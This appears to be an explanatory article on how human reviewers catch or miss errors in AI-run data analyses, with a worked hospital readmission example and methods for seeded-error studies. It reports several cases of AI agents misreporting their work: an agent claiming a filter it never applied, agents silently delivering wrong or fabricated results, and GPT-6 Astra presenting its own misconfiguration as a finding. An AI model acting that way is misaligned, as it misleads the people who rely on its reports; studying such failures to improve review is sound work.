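# Which errors human reviewers catch and miss in data analyses done by AI

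## What the reviewer receives and what can be wrong with it

In human review of an AI-run data analysis, a person checks statistical or computational work done by an AI system. For such an analysis, someone supplies a question and some data, and the system writes the code, runs it and describes the result. Companies already run analyses this way on a large scale. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites Uber's QueryGPT, which handles more than 1.2 million queries a month, and a system inside OpenAI that thousands of employees use to query 70,000 datasets.

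Someone who does an analysis by hand sees the data along the way and can notice, for example, that half the dates are missing. A reviewer of an AI's analysis has to reconstruct the work from whatever the AI provides. The errors a reviewer finds therefore depend on which errors the analysis contains and which parts of the material the reviewer opens.

### What the AI hands over

A full handover contains the request as the user typed it, the data, the commented code, the intermediate tables it produced, a log of every command and its output, the figures, and a written summary. Many products show less. When Gu, Shang and colleagues designed the study reported in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), the assistants on the market gave users a plain-language explanation, commented code and its output, but no easy way to look through the data itself.

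The log that a reviewer receives can be long. The agents that Ma and colleagues tested on database questions averaged between 13 and 30 tool calls per question (a tool call is one command that the agent sends to a database, a code interpreter or a similar tool), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 159 on its longest question. GPT-5.5 tended to write one large program that inspected the tables, queried them and added up the result, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the same work into many small commands.

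Gu and colleagues asked 22 professional analysts to verify AI-generated analyses of real datasets. The analysts used an interface that included more than the tools on the market did: the AI's explanation, the commented code, summary charts, and tables of intermediate data that they could sort, search and filter. They often began by reading the explanation and the code to learn what the AI had done. Once they had noticed a problem, they turned to the data and checked whether the resulting table made sense.

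If reviewers turn to the tables because they suspect a problem, an error that looks fine in the explanation and the code gives them no reason to check there. This is an inference from a qualitative study of 22 analysts, who also used the tables to help them follow the code. But the study made the tables unusually easy to reach, so people using an ordinary product presumably lean more on the written explanation.

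The same paper gives an invented example of how this goes wrong. A seller wants to know how many distinct products bought in November were returned. An analyst called Alex asks an AI how many "items" buyers returned, gets the answer 5, reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer. Two colleagues who did the work themselves got 2. The AI's code did what the explanation described, but it added up the units returned instead of counting distinct products.

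### Kinds of error

Alex's wrong answer came from a conceptual error, which is a mistake in what the AI computes. The AI may answer the wrong question or use the wrong comparison, model or test. Ma and colleagues give a less obvious example. An agent had to find the average rating of books by decade, and it averaged the books' average ratings when it should have averaged the individual reviews. Suppose one book has a single five-star review and another has 99 three-star reviews. The average of the two book averages is 4.0, but the average over all 100 reviews is 3.02, so code that correctly computes the first figure is still wrong if the user asked for the second.

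A data-handling error is a mistake in how the AI interprets, filters, cleans or joins data. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to set two top-five rankings side by side. It combined the lists without a rule for pairing the rows, which produced a well-formed table of all 25 possible pairs. In another example, an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in both tables, ran normally but dropped one year of the data.

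Mechanical errors are slips in carrying out a sound plan, such as using the wrong index, sign, unit or formula. In one of the runs that Ma and colleagues collected, an agent searched medical text for the word MALE, matched it inside FEMALE and mislabelled patients' gender. People make these errors too. In the November example, the text of the paper by Gu and colleagues describes both human analysts filtering for orders marked "Delivered to Buyer" to count the ones that went back to the seller. Filtering is the right plan, but they used the wrong value, and five authors seem to have missed the error even though their paper is about verification.

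Any of these errors can be either something the AI did wrongly or an omission, such as a missing check or an unreported exclusion. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that queries the correct database but leaves out a filter that the task required. In a variant from the same paper, the agent says that it excluded trial accounts when its query included them, so a reviewer who reads only the explanation will not notice the missing filter.

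The classes overlap. The MALE pattern is a slip in one line of code, so it counts as mechanical, but it produces a gender column that does not mean what its name suggests, which is a data-handling problem for anyone who uses the column later. *Trace Integrity* also mentions a clinical analysis that selects patients by the date of their visit when it should have used the date of diagnosis. It is unclear whether the AI misunderstood the question or misread the column, and the reviewer may not need to know. The classes are still useful because the reviewer looks in a different place for each: the plan, the tables, or the individual lines of code.

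### Proteins and readmission: a running example

Suppose a hospital researcher gives an AI the blood-protein measurements and admission records of 400 patients and asks whether the proteins predict who will be readmitted. The AI joins the records, fits a model, and returns a script, a chart and a page of confident prose saying that they do. The case is invented, and it has five planted errors:

1. Some patients came into hospital more than once, and the AI treats each of their admissions as an independent patient.
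2. The AI chooses the most promising proteins using all the data, and only afterwards splits the data into a part for training the model and a part for testing it.
3. The join between the protein measurements and the admission records duplicates some patients.
4. The outcome labels, readmitted or not, have shifted by one row, so that patients carry their neighbours' outcomes.
5. The AI excluded some patients before the analysis and never mentions them.

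None of these five errors stops the code from running. The repeat admissions and the early choice of proteins are conceptual errors. Choosing proteins too early is also data leakage, in which information that would not be available in real use reaches a model in training and inflates its measured accuracy. The join is a data-handling error, the shifted labels are a mechanical error, and the unmentioned patients are an omission.

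### What current systems get wrong

The most detailed count of errors comes from Ma and colleagues, who gave agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 104 questions about 17 datasets. On a single try, the agents answered 57%, 52% and 48% correctly. Two of the researchers read 30 failed runs and identified five types of failure, which GPT-5 then used to label 196 failed runs. Among the runs that finished with a wrong answer, 57% had a faulty implementation, 31% followed a plan that could not have produced the right answer even with perfect execution, and 11% used the wrong data, such as the wrong column.

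A wrong plan is a conceptual error, and using the wrong column is a data-handling error. "Faulty implementation" is harder to classify because its 57% includes a good deal of data handling as well as mechanical slips. The agent had so much data handling to do because the researchers had deliberately made the data messy, like company data. 73% of the questions required it to match identifiers that different databases wrote differently, and 84% required it to extract values from free text.

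The labels also depend on which model assigns them. When GPT-5.4 relabelled the same runs, faulty implementation fell to 44% and wrong plans rose to 42%. The two judges' Cohen's kappa on the three main categories was 0.42 to 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers checked 30 runs by hand and fully agreed with GPT-5 on 20 of them. Despite these disagreements, the labels still support the findings that planning and implementation errors together account for most wrong answers and that agents usually find the right data.

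A bigger limitation for anyone reviewing something like the protein study is that every question in this benchmark has a single correct answer. The researchers left out open-ended questions and anything that needs statistical modelling, so conceptual errors such as choosing the wrong model or misapplying a test cannot occur. The scoring is also lenient, since an answer that contains the right value passes even if it also contains wrong statements.

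The balance of errors looks different on scientific tasks. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) sorts failures by the stage of the analysis at which they first appear: the scope of the question, the choice of variables, the method, the relationship between variables, or the conclusion. In descriptive tasks, the most common failure was choosing or applying the wrong method. In harder tasks, it was getting the relationship wrong, such as its direction, strength or existence. Most of these errors are conceptual, and the question "do these proteins predict readmission?" is about a relationship. However, the labels cover only the first error in each run, so an analysis with a wrong method and an unsupported conclusion counts as one failure, although a reviewer has to find both errors.

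Some failures fit none of the classes well. Besides wrong statistical tests and misread p-values, *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) lists agents that described values and patterns in the raw data without computing anything. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of data-science agents, also reports invented results and masked failures. The closest class is omission, because the analysis itself is missing. A reviewer can catch this by opening the log and looking for the line that produced the number.

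These systems are all older than the best ones now available, and error rates have probably fallen since. For the newest models, the evidence covers the overall quality of the work, not how often each type of error occurs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of benchmark scores, so a high benchmark score is no reason to skip the review.

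*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error from an earlier round of the same exercise. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their token budget, the cap on how much text a model may process or produce, too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, so a mechanical error, the wrong setting, became a conceptual one in the write-up. The models in that round did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, so reviewers will probably see few broken charts.

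### What is left for the reviewer

When an agent runs its own code and a mistake such as a wrong column name stops the program, the agent reads the error message and tries again. Few errors of this sort should reach the reviewer, and the errors that remain are mostly ones that produced no message.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) made tools fail on purpose to compare how agents respond to explicit errors and to plausible wrong values. The agents reacted as if something was wrong 91.3% of the time when they got an explicit error message, and the rate was about the same whether the tool had timed out, gone missing or had a parameter renamed. When the tool returned a plausible wrong value, the rate was 58.8%. Even that slightly overstates how well they detected errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. These were general tool-using agents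 rather than data analysts, and noticing a problem is only the first step in repairing it. The faults also came from the tools, and an agent may well find its own bad decisions harder to notice.

The audit by Yan and colleagues is closer to the reviewer's situation. It covered 580 runs that had scored zero on three data-analysis benchmarks. The runs came from DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own work, here built on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 405 of the runs (70%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure, so a reviewer who relied on it to report failures would miss most of them. Across all 1,054 tasks, it failed to deliver anything only 84 times.

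Yan and colleagues then built a system called RADAR, which records each operation's inputs and outputs and checks new operations against that record. For example, if a complete list of the values in a country column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States". The table gives the share of delivered results that contained a silent error, with and without these checks. The third row is the total minus the two rows above it.

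| Type of silent error | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong calculation, wrong output or fabricated data | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| All silent errors | 41.8% | 28.1% |

Automatic checks removed most of the bad transformations, such as faulty joins, but few errors of scope and selection. Scope and selection errors made up about 42% of DS-STAR's silent errors and about 56% of RADAR's. They include both conceptual errors (the wrong population for the question) and data-handling errors (the wrong file), so the errors that remain are more often conceptual, but not always. This is because a program can compare a filter with the values in a column but can't check whether it matches what the person meant to ask. Yan and colleagues leave that judgement to the agent. As tools of this kind spread, the reviewer's work will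 probably shift from checking joins towards checking the question and the choice of data.

A silent error may also leave a shorter record than a correct analysis would. In one of the datasets that Ma and colleagues corrupted, the agents had to repair a damaged identifier row by row. When they had a hint about the damage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 53 tool calls per run and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 49. Without the hint, they made about 39 and 23 calls respectively, never discovered the damage, and returned the wrong answer. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), which studied agents that fix software bugs, also found that shorter runs tended to go with silent failure. The correlation was weak (−0.26), so a short log doesn't prove that an analysis is wrong, though it isn't reassuring either.

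Rerunning the analysis may not help much. *Confident and Wrong* gave each agent five attempts at every task, and on some tasks the agent submitted five fixes, all of them wrong. The wrong fixes resembled one another far more than they resembled fixes for unrelated tasks. That comparison is weak evidence, since any two fixes for the same bug will have a lot in common, and bug fixing is not data analysis. Still, if the same agent repeats the protein study and gets the same accuracy figure, the reviewer has little more reason to trust it.

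## How detection is measured, and how to test your own reviewers

A reviewer's report lists only the errors the reviewer found, so a laboratory can't work out its reviewers' detection rate from their reports alone. It has to know in advance what is wrong with the analysis, and the simplest way to know that is to plant the errors itself.

### Running a seeded-error study

A trial at the medical journal BMJ shows the basic method. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published papers on randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor errors to each. They sent the papers to the journal's reviewers with the standard guidance and a three-week deadline, and told them that the papers were part of a study. Two researchers who did not know the reviewers' identities then counted the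 major errors that each review identified. Their counts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91.

A laboratory that tests people on AI-run analyses can follow the same steps, starting from a sound analysis, which for the protein study means a version without any of its five errors. Someone who did not build this version should then try to find fault with it. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a real error that the laboratory overlooked would be scored as raising a false alarm. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether programmers notice security flaws in 160 lines of code. They showed the code to two security engineers, ran 13 pilot sessions, and kept revising it to remove every problem except the two planted flaws.

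After planting each error in the code, the laboratory should rerun the analysis and have the AI rewrite its summary, so that the tables, chart and prose all reflect the error. If the script shifts the outcome labels but the chart still comes from the correct version, a reviewer can catch the mismatch without understanding the error. The laboratory can plant an omission by deleting material. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and had to replace the first set because it was too easy for the models. The harder set included deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how a paper's main measure was calculated.

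Some planted errors turn out to be unsuitable for testing reviewers. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to check an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including 34 ratings the researchers had altered. The researchers had to discard eight of the 34, either because expert opinion on the right rating was unclear or because spotting the change took knowledge that wasn't in the video.

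Errors in the same copy can also interfere with one another. If the labels are shifted by a row, an otherwise sound protein study would predict readmission barely better than chance, and a reviewer would probably ask why. If the proteins were also chosen too early, the accuracy can look good again, because among hundreds of proteins some will match even the wrong labels by luck. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put only four errors in each flawed copy. They prepare one clean version of each scientific paper and three flawed versions, each with one error in citations, one in numbers, one in mathematics and one of a general kind. Each type of error is subtle in one version, clear in another and blatant in the third. Their reviewers are AI systems. A human reviewer should get only one version of any analysis, since anyone with two could compare them.

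Reviewers should get the same files, time and instructions in a test as they do in ordinary work. Dong and colleagues warned their experts that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its ratings, but didn't mention that anyone had altered the ratings. A laboratory can do something similar by telling its staff once that planted errors will appear over the coming months, without saying where. It must also withdraw the analyses that contain planted errors before anyone uses them.

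Before the reports come in, the laboratory writes down what will count as a hit. Suppose the faulty join turns 400 patients into 431 rows. "There are more rows than patients" should count because it leads directly to the join, but "Check the data processing" shouldn't, because a reviewer could write that about any analysis. Two people score the reports separately, without knowing who wrote them. The detection rate for each type of error is the number of hits divided by the number of errors planted.

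A reviewer can get a high detection rate by complaining about everything. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 found 66 of Litvak's 100 errors, but it made 704 comments. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were right, because the original papers had problems of their own that Litvak had not catalogued. A clean copy of the analysis avoids this problem, because anything a reviewer reports there is either a false alarm or a real error that the laboratory missed. Zubeldia and colleagues check each report to decide which it is. A reviewer who finds 60% of the errors and raises one false alarm per clean analysis is probably more useful than one who finds 65% and raises ten.

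If reviewers rate how much they agree with each result instead of listing errors, a single figure can cover both hits and false alarms. That figure is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower rating than a randomly chosen sound result. It was 0.77 in the experiment by Dong and colleagues, and guessing would give 0.5.

### Counting natural errors instead

The alternative is to wait until natural errors are discovered and then check which ones reviewers had caught. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) did this for the operating system Chromium OS. Reviewers were more likely to catch defects visible in a few lines of code, such as a miscalculated buffer size, than defects that required running the code or understanding a larger part of it. These defects arose in real work, which is a big advantage over planted ones. But the data exclude defects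 that nobody has found, so they show which types reviewers miss more often, not what share of all defects reviewers catch.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker for research papers. People judged which of the 316 possible mistakes it flagged in 60 published papers were real. Those judgments could not show what share of all mistakes the checker caught, so the researchers also inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers.

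The share of review comments that point to errors is different from the share of errors that reviewers catch. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* criticises a 2015 Microsoft paper, which argued that code reviews often fail to find bugs because only about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect. Comments on style and naming lower that percentage even if reviewers catch every bug.

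There may be no agreed list of conceptual errors to measure detection against. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave summaries of 40 AI-run analyses to reviewers with PhD-level statistical training, three per analysis, and asked whether each analysis had a major methodological error. By majority vote, 31 of the 40 had none, but chance-corrected agreement between pairs of reviewers was only 0.30. A laboratory that used such a vote as its answer key would partly be testing whether its reviewers share the panel's opinions.

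With two or more reviewers, a laboratory can estimate the total number of errors using capture-recapture. Say Ana finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Ana found 6 of Ben's 10, which suggests that she finds about 60% of all errors, so her 12 are 60% of a total of about 20. The two lists contain 16 different errors, which leaves about four that neither found. The calculation assumes that Ana is no more likely to find an error if Ben found it too. Usually both reviewers find the easy errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of what remains too small. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), the method needs at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates, which is more than most laboratories will assign to one analysis.

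### Why rates from different studies don't line up

Seeded studies give proper detection rates, but rates from different studies are hard to compare. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported that BMJ reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in their first test paper, or 29%. If an experiment on spreadsheets gave twice that rate, that wouldn't show that people find slips in formulas more easily than flaws in a trial's design, because nearly everything else about the two studies would differ as well.

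The instructions alone can greatly change how many reviewers find a flaw. When Braz and colleagues gave programmers no special instructions, 3% found a flaw that wrote passwords to a log file and 21% found an outdated method of scrambling passwords. When they asked other programmers to look for security problems in the same code, 46% found the first flaw and 61% found the second.

What reviewers believe about the error rate can also affect how many errors they catch. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gave an AI reviewer nine figures to check in each of a set of AI-written briefs. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. The reviewer was one AI model working to explicit costs, so the size of the effect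 may not carry over to people.

Review time also differs. Lijo uses a simple model from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time needed to find it. If *κ* is 20 minutes, a reviewer with 10 minutes has a 39% chance and a reviewer with 40 minutes has an 86% chance. Real reviewers won't follow the curve exactly, but a detection rate is hard to interpret without the review time.

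Detection rates also vary with the reviewer and the material. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, three leading AI models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. One of them, GPT-5.5 with a long structured prompt, found 18% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics papers and nearly 60% in machine-learning papers. Different AI models had planted the errors in the two sets, which may explain part of the gap.

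Detection rates for different types of error can be compared fairly only within one study, where the same reviewers had the same brief, time and materials, and only if the errors are of similar size. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their severity labels are comparable within a type but not between types, so a "subtle" error in the mathematics may be much harder to find than a "subtle" error in the numbers. A laboratory can reduce this problem by matching errors on their consequences, for example by using a faulty join and an early selection of proteins that each raise the reported accuracy by about the same amount.

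The gap in detection rates between error types also depends on the instructions reviewers get. Without instructions, the programmers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues were seven times as likely to find the outdated method as the logged passwords, but with instructions they were only about a third more likely.

### How seeding can mislead

Planted errors may be easier to fix than natural ones. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students who used an AI to write short programs. The system put a bug into the AI's code when it was correct and left the code alone when it was already wrong. For the first buggy program in each session, the students' next step solved the problem 90% of the time when the bug was planted and 51% of the time when it was natural. Students who edited the code changed a median of 4 characters for a planted bug and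 24 for a natural one. The students already knew from failed tests that something was wrong, so these results measure repair, not detection. Pădurean and colleagues also don't attribute the difference to whether a bug was planted or natural, because the planted bugs were always in otherwise correct code. But an error planted in a data analysis will often also be one small change to something that works.

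Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to put bugs into code written by ChatGPT and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. People found these bugs harder to catch than the natural ones in the same study, but the natural bugs were an easy sample because a person had already caught each of them. Whoever plants the errors can therefore greatly raise or lower the detection rate, and should decide how hard to make them before seeing any results.

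In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko advises researchers to avoid seeded errors and use errors people really made while building spreadsheets for an experiment. A laboratory could do the same with AI-run analyses by carefully solving a task, giving it to several AI systems, keeping the runs that went wrong, and identifying the errors in each. The errors would be natural, and the laboratory would know most of them. But it couldn't choose how many it gets of each type, and finding them all would take a lot of expert time. For a laboratory that has that time, this is probably the best material available.

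The number of errors in a test case can also distort the detection rate. BMJ reviewers would not normally see a paper with 14 errors, and Schroter and colleagues suspect that some stopped looking once they had found enough to justify rejecting it, which would lower the rate. In ordinary work, errors may be so rare that reviewers stop expecting them and miss more of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated baggage in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Looking for a weapon in a picture is very different from reading a script, but as AI systems improve and errors become rarer, a rate measured on test cases full of errors will probably overstate what reviewers catch in ordinary work.

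Reviewers who know that errors have been planted may behave differently. Some BMJ reviewers looked up the original articles, realised that someone had corrupted their copies and searched harder. Regular testing can also change what people look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. Extra trials with a planted target and feedback improved detection, but when all the planted targets were the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other one. Similarly, if a laboratory plants only mechanical errors, its reviewers may get better at finding only that kind.

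### How many planted errors a laboratory needs

If a laboratory plants 20 mechanical errors and its reviewers find 12, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The reviewers may be missing anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths of such errors.

Comparing two types takes more. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*, the number of errors needed of each type is roughly

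*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 60% and 30% this gives 42 errors of each type. For 60% and 45% it gives 173, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. A gross difference such as 80% against 20% needs only about ten.

The formula treats every result as independent. If one reviewer checks several errors of the same type, the results are correlated, since someone who is good at joins will find most of the faulty joins. The usual correction multiplies the required number of errors by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors of that type per reviewer and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With six errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5, so the 42 errors become 63 and the laboratory needs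 11 reviewers. Differences in general skill affect the comparison less, because a reviewer who is better at both types raises both detection rates and much of the effect cancels out.

Showing the same three errors to 14 reviewers produces 42 results, but they mostly describe those three errors, not that type of error in general. The laboratory needs many different errors, spread over several analyses. Zubeldia and colleagues resample whole papers, not single errors, when they calculate their intervals, because some papers are harder than others. Panko recommends at least 30 to 50 participants per condition, which few laboratories can manage. With five or six reviewers, a laboratory can find a large weakness, but it should treat smaller differences as hints.

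### What is left after review

The expected number of errors left after review is the number present multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. The table shows this calculation for a batch of analyses with ten mechanical and five conceptual errors. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that two reviewers miss errors independently.

| Type of error | Present | Detection rate | Left after one reviewer | Left after two |
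|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 10 | 60% | 4 | 1.6 |
| Conceptual | 5 | 30% | 3.5 | 2.45 |

One reviewer misses a much larger share of the conceptual errors than of the mechanical ones, yet slightly more mechanical errors remain because there were twice as many to begin with. The mechanical errors aren't necessarily the bigger problem, since four in a minor table may do less damage than one wrong comparison.

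A seeded study can't supply the "present" column, because the laboratory chose how many errors to plant. Litvak suggests estimating it by dividing the number of errors reviewers find in ordinary work by their detection rate. If they find six mechanical errors and the rate is 60%, there were probably about ten. But the rate was measured on only 20 planted errors, and its interval means the total could be anywhere from 8 to 15, with 2 to 9 of them missed. The method doesn't work for errors that reviewers never find, because it would mean dividing by a detection rate of zero.

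The last column of the table calculates the combined detection rate as 1 minus the product of the reviewers' miss rates, a standard formula that *Context Engineering* (2026) also applies to review tools. If two reviewers each miss 40% of mechanical errors, 16% would get past both, so together they would find 84%. If each finds 30% of conceptual errors, together they would find 51% and miss 49%, compared with 16% of mechanical errors.

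The real gain is usually smaller, because some errors are hard for everyone. If half the mechanical errors are easy, with a 90% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 30% chance, one reviewer still finds 60% on average. Two reviewers find 99% of the easy ones and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall rather than 84%. In Litvak's results, all eleven AI systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500.

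People with different skills may do better than that. In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, El Emam and Wieczorek examined 605 natural defects that pairs of inspectors had logged in a data-analysis program. Only 23% of the defects in one set and 24% in the other were found by both inspectors. El Emam and Wieczorek attribute this to inspectors specialising in different types of defect, but low overlap could also mean that each inspector missed a lot. A laboratory can test whether this holds for its own staff by giving the same seeded analyses to a statistician and a data engineer, separately, and counting the errors that at least one of them reports.

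## Judging the question, the design and the model

In the protein study, the AI treats each hospital admission as a separate patient. To see how this affects the result, suppose each of the 400 patients had two admissions, and 200 patients have a high level of some protein and 200 a low level. The AI's table then has 800 rows, 400 per group. Patients came back to hospital after 35% of admissions in the high group and 27% in the low group, a difference of 8 percentage points.

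If the rows came from 800 different people, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.35 × 0.65/400 + 0.27 × 0.73/400) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from 1.6 to 14.4 points. The interval excludes zero, so the AI reports that the protein predicts readmission.

But a patient who comes back after one admission is more likely to come back after the next, so the second row for each patient adds less information than a new patient would. The correction multiplies the square of the standard error by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, the same factor as for a reviewer who checks several errors. Here *m* is the number of admissions per patient and *ρ* is the correlation between one patient's outcomes. With two admissions and a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 1.7, the standard error rises to 4.2 points and the interval runs from −0.3 to 16.3. The 800 admissions then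 carry about as much information as 471 separate patients, and the data no longer rule out that the protein makes no difference. With a correlation of 0.3, the interval would be 0.7 to 15.3, which still excludes zero, so the harm the error does depends on how strongly each patient's outcomes are correlated.

When an analysis wrongly treats a patient's repeated admissions as independent, no line of the script looks wrong. The command that fits the model is the same whether each row is a patient or an admission. A correct script would also specify which rows belong to the same patient, usually through one extra setting, but nothing shows that the setting is missing. A reviewer can find the error in a minute by comparing the number of rows with the number of different patient IDs, but only if they think to count. Finding it takes both a statistician's knowledge that repeated measurements aren't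 independent and a hospital researcher's knowledge that the same people keep coming back.

### Errors that break a well-known rule

The rule about repeated measurements is the same in every study, so a trained reviewer should find a breach of it more easily than an error specific to one dataset. In the BMJ trial, a large test of how often trained reviewers apply rules like this, Schroter and colleagues randomised 607 of the journal's reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first test paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a small rise from 29% to 33%.

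In all three papers, the error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Randomisation is central to a randomised trial, so the rule is very well known. Reviewers caught the other eight major errors much less often. For the first paper, the average detection rate across those eight was roughly a quarter, though the exact figure depends on how many reviewers caught the biased randomisation overall.

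Reviewers also differed a lot in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on journal publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. A reviewer one standard deviation above the average therefore found four or five of the nine errors, and a reviewer one below found one or none.

Reviewers who didn't reject the papers found fewer errors. They may have been more lenient because they noticed fewer errors, or the reviewers who rejected the papers may have decided first and then searched harder for reasons. Either way, approval from a single expert is weak evidence that a design is sound.

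Some reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to reject a paper, and an earlier BMJ experiment lends this suspicion some support. The journal planted eight errors, and no reviewer found more than five. One reviewer later explained in a letter to Times Higher Education that the paper had been beyond saving, so the review listed three fatal flaws and offered a closer look if the editors wanted one. That is sensible for a journal, because three fatal flaws are enough for a decision, but it works badly when an AI runs the analysis, because the AI will fix the three listed flaws and return an analysis that still contains the rest. A laboratory should ask its reviewers to keep looking after they find fatal flaws, or have someone review the repaired version from the beginning.

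Training helped briefly. Schroter and colleagues reported in 2004 that the trial's two trained groups caught 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in the paper that followed the training, while the untrained group caught 2.13. Six months later the difference had gone. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. The BMJ's training was short, and longer courses might do more, but a one-day workshop probably won't enable a laboratory's staff to find most conceptual errors.

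### What readers without statistical training notice

Many people who ask an AI for an analysis have never learned these rules. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people in marketing, sales or business development. All of them used marketing data at least once a month, and none had worked as a programmer or data scientist. The participants judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of marketing and sales data from an invented television company.

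The AI, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote code until it had a version that ran without errors, then explained its methods and results in plain language. Participants saw only the explanation. Virk and Liu checked every explanation against the code and corrected it where necessary, so any flaw in the approach appeared in the explanation. To make participants suspicious, they highlighted a warning on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, had participants first restate the method in their own words, and gave the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of $8.

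Even so, participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and many were caught by only one person. All ten people missed some of the flaws that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning that a user who overlooks them could make a bad decision.

Participants could spot one safety-critical flaw without using statistics. The AI was asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed.

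In another task, the AI compared two models for predicting sales and picked the one with the lower mean squared error, about 134 million, a number that means little to most people. Its square root, about 11,600, is roughly the size of a typical error in the units of the sales figures, and a reader could compare that with average sales to judge whether the model is useful. The explanation gave neither the square root nor average sales. The AI had also tested the models on 20% of the data, less than six weeks' worth. A marketing associate found no obvious deficiencies and thought it productive to compare two models. A chief marketing officer did better, complaining that no data or illustration backed up the result.

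Virk and Liu sorted the flaws by the knowledge they involved, and a flaw could belong to more than one category. Of the flaws participants found, 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing, and 40.7% could be found without expertise in either. The paper gives the total as 79, which can't be right for these percentages because a third of 79 isn't a whole number. All three percentages would fit a total of 54.

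These figures describe the flaws that people found, so they aren't detection rates. If most of the flaws in an analysis are technical, most of the flaws found will be too, even if readers are bad at spotting technical flaws. The figures do show that people without technical training can make valid technical criticisms, though some of the criticisms were wrong. For example, a real estate manager wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing than for training, which would usually leave too little to build a good model.

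Participants flagged explicit flaws, such as faulty logic, more often than missing elements. When the AI had to add new variables to help predict sales, nobody named the ones it should have added. Virk and Liu don't give separate rates for the two kinds of flaw, so the size of the gap is unknown. The repeat admissions would also be hard to spot, because the error is a step missing from the script.

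Virk and Liu then tried two ways to make the AI's choices easier to question, with 18 new participants and new AI answers. Each person reviewed four answers written as numbered steps, and four that also listed two alternatives to each step. For example, the alternatives to the mean squared error were the average absolute error and the share of variation that the model explains.

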